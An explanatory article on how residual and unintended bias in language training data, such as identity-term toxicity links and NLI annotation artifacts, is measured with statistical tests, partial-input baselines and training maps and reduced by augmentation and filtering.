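# Residual and unintended bias in language training data: how it is found and removed before deployment

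## What bias in a text dataset is, and how some of it survives cleaning

Bias in a text dataset is a systematic slant in the content of the texts or in the labels people have attached to them. A language system can absorb this slant in training. Developers often try to reduce it beforehand by deleting or rewriting passages, correcting labels, or giving some examples more weight than others. Debiasing is any deliberate change to data, training or a model that aims to reduce a named bias. Some bias usually remains after cleaning, and cleaning sometimes adds more. Both count as residual bias if they can be measured.

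Researchers use the word "bias" loosely. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found their motivations often vague or inconsistent. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, found that 155 of 189 papers gave no working definition. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, adopt a definition from the standards body ISO that suits datasets, under which data bias consists of properties of the data that, if not addressed, lead to systems that perform better or worse for different groups.

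### Four kinds of training data

Labelled examples are texts with an answer attached, such as a comment marked "toxic" or "not toxic". A classifier trained on them learns to use whatever in the text helps predict the label, and ordinary training doesn't restrict it to the labeller's reasons.

A pretraining corpus is the text, mostly from the web, from which a language model first learns. The model practises predicting the next word, and in doing so picks up which words tend to occur together. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), these corpora contain trillions of words and word fragments, and most draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive overrepresents wikis, news sites and blogs, and is heavily skewed towards English. Developers then filter the text, using a word list or classifier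 to choose which texts to exclude.

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a judge preferred. Developers often use it to train a reward model, which learns to score answers roughly as the judges would. They then use those scores to train another model. Ziems and colleagues note that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build one widely used set. A model trained on that set learns the preferences of a very small group.

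The newest kind of training data is text written by other models. Stanford, for instance, trained Alpaca to follow instructions using examples generated by the larger model GPT-3.5. A model trained this way learns to imitate another model, including its biases, and it becomes harder to trace any given habit back to the human text it came from.

### Two senses of "bias"

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a dataset or system represents or treats groups of people. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which presents bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, defines it more narrowly as unequal treatment that arises from historical and structural differences in power. A simple case is a corpus in which doctors are nearly always men. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns from such text that doctors wear white coats and carry stethoscopes, and might also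 learn that they are typically male.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the text and its label that holds in the dataset but isn't part of the task. It need not involve people. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model trained on the hypotheses alone reached 61.6% accuracy on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The same model with both sentences reached 89.4%. The wording of the hypotheses therefore predicts many of the labels, although the experiment doesn't show how much the model that saw both sentences used those clues.

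Accidental links also occur outside classification. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a date that repeatedly appears in correct answers but has no bearing on whether they are correct. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) strengthened such links in controlled synthetic data and found that language models then confidently gave false answers that matched the links. Training the models to refuse when unsure did not fix this.

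Bias in both senses often appears in the same dataset. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and found the word "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly a tenth of the comments were toxic, this implies that more than half of the comments containing the word were abusive. Classifiers trained on the data gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The link between the word and toxicity is spurious, because the word does not make a comment abusive, and it is also a social bias, because it harms people who write about being gay.

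Harm from social bias comes in two main forms. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

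### Two gaps

Suppose a system reads biographies and names each person's occupation. It recognises 85 of 100 male surgeons as surgeons, and 70 of 100 female surgeons. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of true cases that a system recognises, here 15 percentage points. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, write the share for a gender g and an occupation y as a conditional probability:

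TPR(g, y) = P(predicted occupation = y | gender = g, true occupation = y)

TPR stands for "true positive rate", and the gap is the TPR of one gender minus that of the other.

Such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. Among 1,000 surgeons, of whom 200 are women, a system with the rates above would recognise 140 of the women and 680 of the 800 men. Women make up 20% of the surgeons but only about 17% of those the system identifies, so a recruiter who relied on its output would see a field even more male than the real one. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that a group's share of the correctly identified people falls below its share of the occupation whenever the group is a minority in that occupation and has the lower true positive rate.

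The false-positive gap compares groups on the opposite error. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 18 of 100 harmless comments that mention gay people and 6 of 100 that do not. The gap is 12 points. The same classifier might catch abusive comments equally well in both sets, so a system can do well on one gap and badly on the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) therefore defines a stricter standard, "equalized odds", which requires both error rates to match across groups. It still allows groups to receive positive decisions at different overall rates, provided that the difference comes from the true outcomes.

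Both gaps take the recorded answers as the truth.

### The usual order of work

To clean a dataset, the developer first names a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race or disability that should not drive a decision, and defines what would count as bias with respect to it. The developer then measures that bias in the raw data, changes the data, and repeats the measurement. Only then is a model trained, tested for its behaviour and released.

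Görge and colleagues built a pipeline that follows this order for gender, religion and age, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to identify and reduce bias in data but gives little practical guidance. A language model first helps to list words that refer to each group. The pipeline uses these lists to find relevant sentences and calculate how evenly the dataset represents the groups. It then filters out sentences that state a stereotype. Finally, it fills the gaps in representation by counterfactual augmentation, which adds copies of examples with one feature, such as gender, changed and the rest kept the same. The simplest version swaps "he" for "she", and the pipeline also includes a version that checks grammar and context.

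In the second measurement, representation was more even and explicit stereotypes were rarer. The researchers then trained several existing models further on the cleaned text, but the models did not consistently score better on standard bias tests. Further training on any text can shift a model's scores, so a model trained on the cleaned text should be compared with the same model trained on the uncleaned text. Görge and colleagues point out that some earlier studies compared their retrained models only with the original model.

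### Where bias slips through

A check for bias covers only the features someone chose to measure. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with four labelled phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so a check on single words finds no bias. A model can still get every training example right by memorising word pairs, but it will then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

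Reducing one bias can also worsen others that nobody checks. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models, aimed each at one type of stereotype, and then measured gender, race, religion and profession bias together. The targeted bias sometimes fell, but other biases frequently rose or the model's language became less coherent. Where the targeted bias fell, a test of that attribute alone would have shown a success and missed these side effects. The techniques alter the model or its prompt, so the result applies to data cleaning only by analogy.

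Deleting a protected attribute from a dataset does not remove its proxies, which are permitted details, such as a college or a hobby, from which a reader or a model can infer the attribute. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and gendered words from biographies, the gaps between men and women shrank but stayed significant. They compare the deletion to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain, where the panel cannot see the candidates but can still hear their shoes, so some orchestras also roll out a carpet.

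The labels themselves may be wrong. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared raters who identified as LGBTQ with a control group. One comment expressed fear for the gay members of the writer's family, and 80% of the control raters called it toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, and every LGBTQ rater called it toxic, while no control rater did. These are single comments, not averages, but they show how labels can hide a false-positive gap. If the control group's verdicts become the official labels, a classifier that flags the first comment is scored as correct, so its error isn't counted as a false positive.

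Cleaning tools have their own biases. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, contains only examples that its annotators judged harmless. The hate-speech filter used for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, rated 7.81% of them toxic, and another classifier, HateBERT, rated 31.16% toxic. Dolma's filter was trained on labelled toxic comments, so bias in a filter's training data can affect which text enters a pretraining corpus. To measure whether these classifiers wrongly flag queer slang more often than other slang, one would also need their error rates on comparable harmless slang from other groups.

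Filtering can also concentrate the problem. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports how often the word "gay" appeared in outputs that an automatic toxicity scorer flagged. It appeared in 4.1% of those from an ordinary model and 30.2% of those from a model trained on text filtered for toxicity. Part of that rise may have occurred only because other flagged material disappeared. But one of the researchers read 50 of the flagged outputs and judged about a third to be false alarms.

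Some bias starts outside the data. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (Bansal, 2022) lists over-amplification as one origin of bias, in which a model can pick up a small difference between groups and enlarge it during learning. A dataset with only a trace of bias left may therefore still produce a noticeably biased system.

### Which correlations are faults

All of this assumes that a developer can tell a bad correlation from a good one, and researchers disagree about how. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" in a film review should be uninformative on its own, since a competent reader knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic. Each word in a two-label dataset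 should therefore appear equally often with either label. They grant that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but they want to find out whether a machine understands what it reads.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats different kinds of correlation as the same. In a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with praise. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentence positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. Only the correlation between "pizza" and praise is accidental, and it could easily reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza. The strict rule would also impose conditions that real language almost never meets. In a small grammar that Eisenstein analyzes, foods would have to be unrelated to opinions, and negated sentences would have to be exactly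 as common as plain ones in both positive and negative reviews.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the strict argument for the sake of discussion and extend it from single words to pairs and longer combinations, which can also mislead. But balancing the pairs in their four-phrase dataset too, for example by adding "very good" with a negative label, leaves nothing to learn. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal from any dataset. They add that many correlations are worth keeping as defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that had not learned this would interpret text less accurately.

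*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a finer distinction, using two probabilities for each word. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the word were replaced with another that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it in combination with other words. Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious to the extent that it is insufficient, and they concede that this makes nearly every word spurious to some degree. Their definition is therefore close to that of Gardner and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about the remedy, since deleting "not"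 would make the task impossible.

Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify a harmful correlation without knowledge of the task, and current practice fits this conclusion. *UNMASK* (2026), a detection tool, uses a language model to propose patterns that are common in the data but "not logically necessary" for the task. This method still requires a judgement about the task, but a model makes it instead of a person.

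The dispute hardly matters for the word "gay" in toxicity data. "I am a gay man" is just as harmless when another fitting word replaces "gay", so every one of these accounts treats the correlation between the word and toxicity as a fault. Occupations are harder to judge. If most surgeons in a population are men, a correlation between surgery and maleness is accurate and may help a system guess correctly more often, but it also lowers the share of women whom the system recognises. No test on the text can settle whether that is acceptable, so Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour they consider harmful, to whom, and why.

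## Finding accidental links between words and labels

The simplest way to find correlations between words and labels is to count how often each word appears with each label and check whether chance could explain an uneven count. A correlation found this way is not necessarily a fault, but Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding. They turned this count into a formal test.

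### Testing one word at a time

Take a word that appears n times in a dataset. Let p be the share of those appearances that carry a particular label, and p0 the share to expect if the word had nothing to do with the label. The test statistic is

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

The denominator is how far p would typically stray from p0 by chance alone, so z measures the imbalance as a multiple of that distance. If the word and the label are unrelated, z exceeds 3 in only about one in 740 tests.

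The inference dataset SNLI has three labels in roughly equal numbers, so p0 is 1/3. The labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, by Serrano, Dodge and Smith, reports that 2,381 of the training examples contain the word "nobody" and that 2,368 of these are contradictions. That makes p about 0.995, which is 0.661 above p0. The typical chance deviation is √(0.2222/2,381), or 0.0097, so z is about 68.

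Negation became linked to contradiction because crowd workers had to invent one hypothesis per label for each photo caption, and denying something in the caption is a quick way to contradict it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trace other links to the workers' instructions, which used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that follows from it. "Animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the words most closely tied to entailment.

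Gururangan and colleagues used an older measure, pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. When the labels are equally common, it ranks words by p, so a word that appears three times, always in contradictions, ranks above "nobody". Researchers have to adjust the measure to keep such words out. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, while *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses a version that gives weight to the logarithm of a phrase's frequency, which identified "nobody is".

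The z-statistic needs no separate correction for rare words because its formula includes n, the number of times a word appears. The word that appears three times gets a z of only 2.4. A word that appears 20,000 times and has one label 36% of the time gets a z of 8, although that rate is less than three percentage points above chance. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

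Such mild links seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. On SNLI, the models gave the linked label between 8 and 15 points more probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the experiment doesn't show how much this leaning matters in a full sentence.

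A large z doesn't necessarily mean a large bias, because z also grows with the dataset. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who starts from balanced examples with two labels and, whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability r. The favoured label's share of the word's appearances then settles at 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.1 that is 52.6%, however much data the writer produces. This skew gives a z of about 0.5 over 100 appearances of the word, which looks like noise, and 5.3 over 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. For the same reason, the number of flagged words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

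### Correcting for thousands of tests

SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. If a developer tested each word at the 1% significance level, about 280 would appear linked to a label even in a dataset with no real links. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the threshold for z from 2.3 to about 5 and keeps the chance of any false alarm across the vocabulary below 1%. A very large number of words in SNLI still exceed this threshold.

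This caution leads to missed links, especially for rare words. A word that appears 200 times and carries one label 43% of the time is noticeably skewed, but its z is only 2.9. Terms for small social groups often fall into this range.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values (the probabilities of seeing such an imbalance by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k/m times a chosen rate, say 5%. The last p-value that is no larger than its threshold counts as a finding, as do all those before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings but allows some. Serrano and colleagues instead avoid running many tests by pooling the most skewed words into a single permutation test on a trained model's errors.

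### Hiding half of the input

Developers can use a partial-input baseline to look for links without a list of words. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The developer deletes all but one part of the input from both the training and the test examples, trains a model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. The model that reached 61.6% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone is a recent example, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes another.

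In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, a later dataset that draws on several genres. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35% on either. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reported 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI with a neural network. They tried ten datasets and did better than guessing the most common label on six. On one of these six, which other researchers had converted automatically from a different task, their model scored 86.6% without seeing the premise, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that read both sentences.

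Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the accidental clues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, dispute that inference. They took examples whose label a weak model had predicted correctly, in most cases from one part of the text alone, and edited the rest so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert originally contradicted a premise that placed her in a lush green field, and the edited premise moved her to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep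 its old answer. Across 600 edited examples, a full-input model was right at least 75% of the time for every kind of label change except neutral to entailment, where it was right only 42% of the time. The model therefore used the premise, though not reliably in every case, so a high partial-input score shows only that the dataset contains usable clues.

Even that conclusion needs care with current language models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on trivial cues, such as choosing the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. Others tried to work out the missing question.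 On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence, but reconstructing a question takes knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

A weak model is better at detecting these links because it has little except surface patterns to rely on. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even small fine-tuned models do well when they see only the answer options. On MMMU Pro, a visual test with ten options per question, the researchers reached 51% without showing the model the image or the question. Developers who use large models need more than one, because any single model's verdicts are noisy. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in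 multiple-choice tests, therefore flags a shortcut by majority vote among three models.

### Patterns that only appear in combination

A low partial-input score does not clear a dataset either. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with inference examples to which they had added code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. The pair determines the label:

| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
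|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so its z is zero. The code is useless to a model that sees only one of the sentences, but a model that sees both can use it to label every example correctly without understanding either sentence. Checking z for single words misses this pattern, just as it misses the "very good" and "not bad" phrases of Schwartz and Stanovsky, except that here the words are spread across two sentences.

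Natural data contains milder cases. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously failed. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

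Most pairs of words are far too rare to show a significant link to a label, although every pair can be tested in principle. A vocabulary of 28,000 words yields about 392 million pairs, which raises the Bonferroni threshold for z only from 5 to about 6.6. To exceed that threshold, a pair must appear more than 20 times, always with the same label. Longer combinations are even rarer than pairs. Some patterns involve a sentence's length or its overlap with another sentence rather than particular words. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and MNLI hypotheses that repeat much of the premise tend to be entailments.

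In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) conclude that nobody can list every lexical bias in advance, partly because the same word can point to different labels in different contexts. Researchers have therefore turned to methods that start from a model's behaviour instead of a list.

### Maps of easy and hard examples

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record how a model's view of each example changes during training. After each epoch, or full pass through the data, they note the probability that the model gives to the example's recorded label. The average over E epochs is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability:

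confidence = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability = √( (1/E) Σ (pₑ − confidence)² )

where pₑ is the probability after epoch e. Suppose the probabilities for one example over four epochs are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. Its confidence is 0.5 and its variability about 0.25, which makes it "ambiguous". An example that stays near 0.95 is "easy to learn", and one that stays near 0.07 is "hard to learn".

"Dataset Cartography" mapped four datasets and found that most examples were easy for a model to learn. Many of the hard ones had wrong labels. For example, one sentence in WinoGrande, a test of common sense, reads: "Jason got into a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because ___ managed their fortune poorly." The recorded answer is Joel, but the correct answer is Jason.

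The map suggests where to look for a bias but doesn't identify it. Gardner and colleagues ran their z-test on the ambiguous part of SNLI and found far fewer suspicious words than in a random sample of the same size. The accidental links must therefore be concentrated elsewhere, most plausibly among the easy examples, where a model can succeed early by following them. Many examples are easy for other reasons, though, so someone still has to read the easy examples or run a word test on them.

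The hard region needs more care, because an example can be hard only because it breaks an accidental pattern. This is probably true of the 13 SNLI examples that contain "nobody" but are not contradictions. If so, a developer who deleted the whole region as labelling errors would leave "nobody" only in contradictions. Swayamdipta and colleagues found the measures fairly stable when they retrained the same model from different random starting points, but using a different type of model can move an example to another region. They also used the maps to select training examples by difficulty.

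### Clusters of errors

If a classifier treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, its errors will be concentrated among examples that contain "not" but are not contradictions. A developer can look for such concentrations by grouping similar examples and checking which groups have high error rates. *UNMASK*, the detection tool that uses a language model to propose patterns, builds on several earlier systems of this kind. One, by Sohoni and colleagues, clusters examples by their representations inside a trained classifier. The clusters are numbered rather than named, so a person must work out what the examples in each one have in common. Another, by Menon and Srivastava, describes systematic errors in plain language.

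Error clusters form only when there are counterexamples to an accidental link, so the method is weakest when the link is nearly perfect. In SNLI, for example, 13 exceptions to the "nobody" rule would be hard to notice among about 549,000 training examples.

### Asking a language model for suspicious features

The simplest method is to ask a language model what looks odd in the dataset, but this was unreliable when *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested it on texts with planted correlations. The language model read batches of 1,000 texts and could name up to ten correlations per batch. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, did better. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic or style, and the researchers looked for pairs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. In CivilComments,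 a large set of online comments with toxicity labels, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. A person still has to sort through the results because there are so many possible pairs.

*UNMASK*, evaluated in August 2026, keeps the language model but tests its suggestions. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns. For each pattern, it writes short code that checks whether a text has the pattern, so the program can count every occurrence exactly. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the program tests each pattern against each label with Fisher's exact test, which is related to the z-test but also works for small counts. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and repeats the test on examples it had set aside.

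On MNLI, the model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 distinct ones reached the statistical tests. The program kept the ten with the best scores. That limit was set in advance, so 10 out of 625 is not a success rate. The ten included known biases, such as negation in the hypothesis and heavy word overlap between the two sentences.

A pattern in the data may not affect a model, so the last stage tests whether it does. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the rewrite. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for the linked label falls. In this test, BERT, an older language model that researchers often use as a classifier, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and the more thoroughly trained RoBERTa relied on six. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct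 label.

Of the ten patterns, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had the strongest link to its label, and it was the only one that failed on both models. *UNMASK* treats this as proof that a model can leave a strong correlation unused. The evidence is weak, because only 27 rewritten pairs were available, and the researchers estimated that a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The average fall in probability was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that passed on BERT.

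False alarms were clearer in film reviews. In each of two sentiment datasets, ten patterns passed every statistical test, nearly all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough for the rewriting test, and all thirteen failed it. If a shortcut means a pattern that the classifier depends on, all thirteen were false alarms that the statistical tests alone would not have caught. On the strict view of Gardner and colleagues, they would still count as faults in the data.

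The most relevant trial for social bias used CivilComments. Six of the ten selected patterns contained words for identity groups. Together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female", although the program was not given those annotations. Ranking single words by mutual information found none of the eight, because the top ten words were all insults. The program's own list also included insults such as "idiot", which most people would regard as a fair sign of toxicity, so a person still has to review the results.

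Better detection of accidental links led to better repair with one method but not with another. When the researchers used the patterns to rebalance the data for BERT's final layer, accuracy on the lowest-scoring combination of identity group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Single words that had passed the same statistical tests gave 68.2%, and untested suggestions from the language model gave 65.1%. With a different repair method, the single words did better, giving 69.3% against 66.0% for the patterns.

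A full run on MNLI cost $9.54 in language model fees, so price is not an obstacle. The main limit is that every pattern must fit into a line of code, which rules out topic, tone and most aspects of style.

Similar methods now exist for reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six features that might raise an answer's score without making it better. To test them, the researchers added the features to rejected answers without changing their substance, then trained three reward models further on the modified data. All three improved more on two tests of bias than they did after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. This supports the six features as a group but doesn't confirm each one individually.

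An empty result is harder to interpret. When *UNMASK* searched a set of preference data about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate patterns survived. The data may have no surface clues, or it may have clues that the program cannot express.

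## Reweighting, filtering and adding labelled examples

A developer who has found an accidental link between a word and a label can weaken it by adding examples that break the link, dropping examples that follow it, or changing how much each example counts in training. These methods don't change the existing labels, and they differ mainly in how much the developer has to know about the bias beforehand.

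### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues added examples to repair the toxicity classifier that gave high scores to "I am a gay man". They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. For the terms with the worst imbalance, they added harmless text containing the term until the toxic share of texts with that term matched the toxic share of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. Harmless comments containing these terms were too rare to collect cheaply, so they used passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were.

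The repair needed only 4,620 passages, compared with 127,820 original comments. Since any extra text might have helped, the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia. They tested all the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, which they made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything". For each term t they calculated the false-positive rate, FPRₜ, and added up the distances from the overall rate:

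unevenness = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The total was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the balanced model. A single model tested on 51 terms could not exceed 51, so these totals presumably cover all ten training runs of each model. If so, the average term's rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points in the original model and by 10 to 11 points in the balanced model. The classifier's general quality hardly changed, with the chance that it ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one going from 96.0% to 95.9%.

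The balanced model therefore kept more than two-thirds of the original unevenness. The method also depends on someone listing the right words, and Dixon and colleagues point out that words such as "white" and "black" are difficult because they have many other uses. The added passages are encyclopaedic prose, so a classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless only in that style, although the improvement on conversational templates suggests that the effect carried over at least partly to conversational text.

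Developers can now have a language model write the extra examples. *CoBA* (2025), for instance, uses one to build new training texts from semantic triples, which are short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. However, text written by a model can introduce new artefacts.

### Dropping easy examples

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a filter called AFLite that doesn't need a list of words. It is based on the assumption that if a very simple model can predict an example's label, the example probably contains an accidental clue.

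The developer first trains a large model on a small part of the data, a tenth in the case of SNLI, and sets that part aside. This model turns every remaining example into a list of numbers. AFLite then splits the remaining examples at random many times, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and testing it on the other. An example's predictability score is the share of the classifiers tested on it that got its label right, so an example that 19 of 20 classifiers got right scores 0.95. AFLite removes a batch of the highest-scoring examples and repeats the splitting and scoring on the rest. It stops when too few examples score above a chosen threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

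On SNLI, the filter kept 182,000 of about 550,000 examples. Le Bras and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa separately on these examples, the full data and a random sample of 182,000. They then tested the three models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to identify models that rely on shared words. For example, "The nurse near the driver sang" doesn't imply "The driver sang", although the second sentence consists of consecutive words from the first. On pairs of this type, the model trained on filtered data was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the full data and 19.6% for the random sample.

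Gains elsewhere were smaller, and some results were worse. The full data gave better results on questions about who did what to whom (72.6% against 69.9%), and the random sample did best on questions that require world knowledge.

With a stricter setting, AFLite cut SNLI to 92,000 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. The method itself causes part of this drop, because the filter used RoBERTa's own representations to identify which examples were too easy. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter must have removed some examples that were easy for legitimate reasons. It also left some clues to the label in the hypotheses. A model given only the hypothesis scored 48.5%, down from 72.0% but still above the 33% or so expected from guessing.

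*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* argues that a full model's score should be compared with the hypothesis-only score rather than with the score from guessing. RoBERTa scored 20.6 points above the hypothesis-only score on the original data and 14.1 points above it on the filtered data. The hypothesis-only score was a little over three-quarters of the full score on both datasets, so the filter lowered both scores by about the same proportion.

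Schwartz and Stanovsky describe filtering as one side of an arms race. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, used AFLite to remove easy examples, and the first models scored 79%. Larger models later reached 90%. A developer can respond by filtering with a stronger model, which picks up subtler patterns, but enough filtering leaves nothing to learn, just as balancing every combination of words does. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering reduces some accidental links and can help models generalise, but they object to the goal of removing all such links.

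### Filters on toxic-language data

A filter that doesn't need a word list could be useful for social bias, since nobody can list every word or style of speech that might be affected. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried AFLite on 86,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. They also tried the training maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues, keeping only the easy, only the ambiguous or only the hard examples. Each method kept a third of the training data. The researchers looked at how toxicity was linked to particular words and to African American English, a dialect that annotators tend to rate as more toxic than it is.

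The filters reduced the correlation between swear words and the toxic label from 0.67 to 0.60 with AFLite and to 0.58 among the hard examples. The correlation between African American English and the toxic label fell from 0.41 to 0.36 and 0.29, respectively.

The trained classifiers improved much less:

| Training data | Harmless tweets in African American English wrongly flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Ratio |
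|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.59 |
| Hard examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| All, some relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

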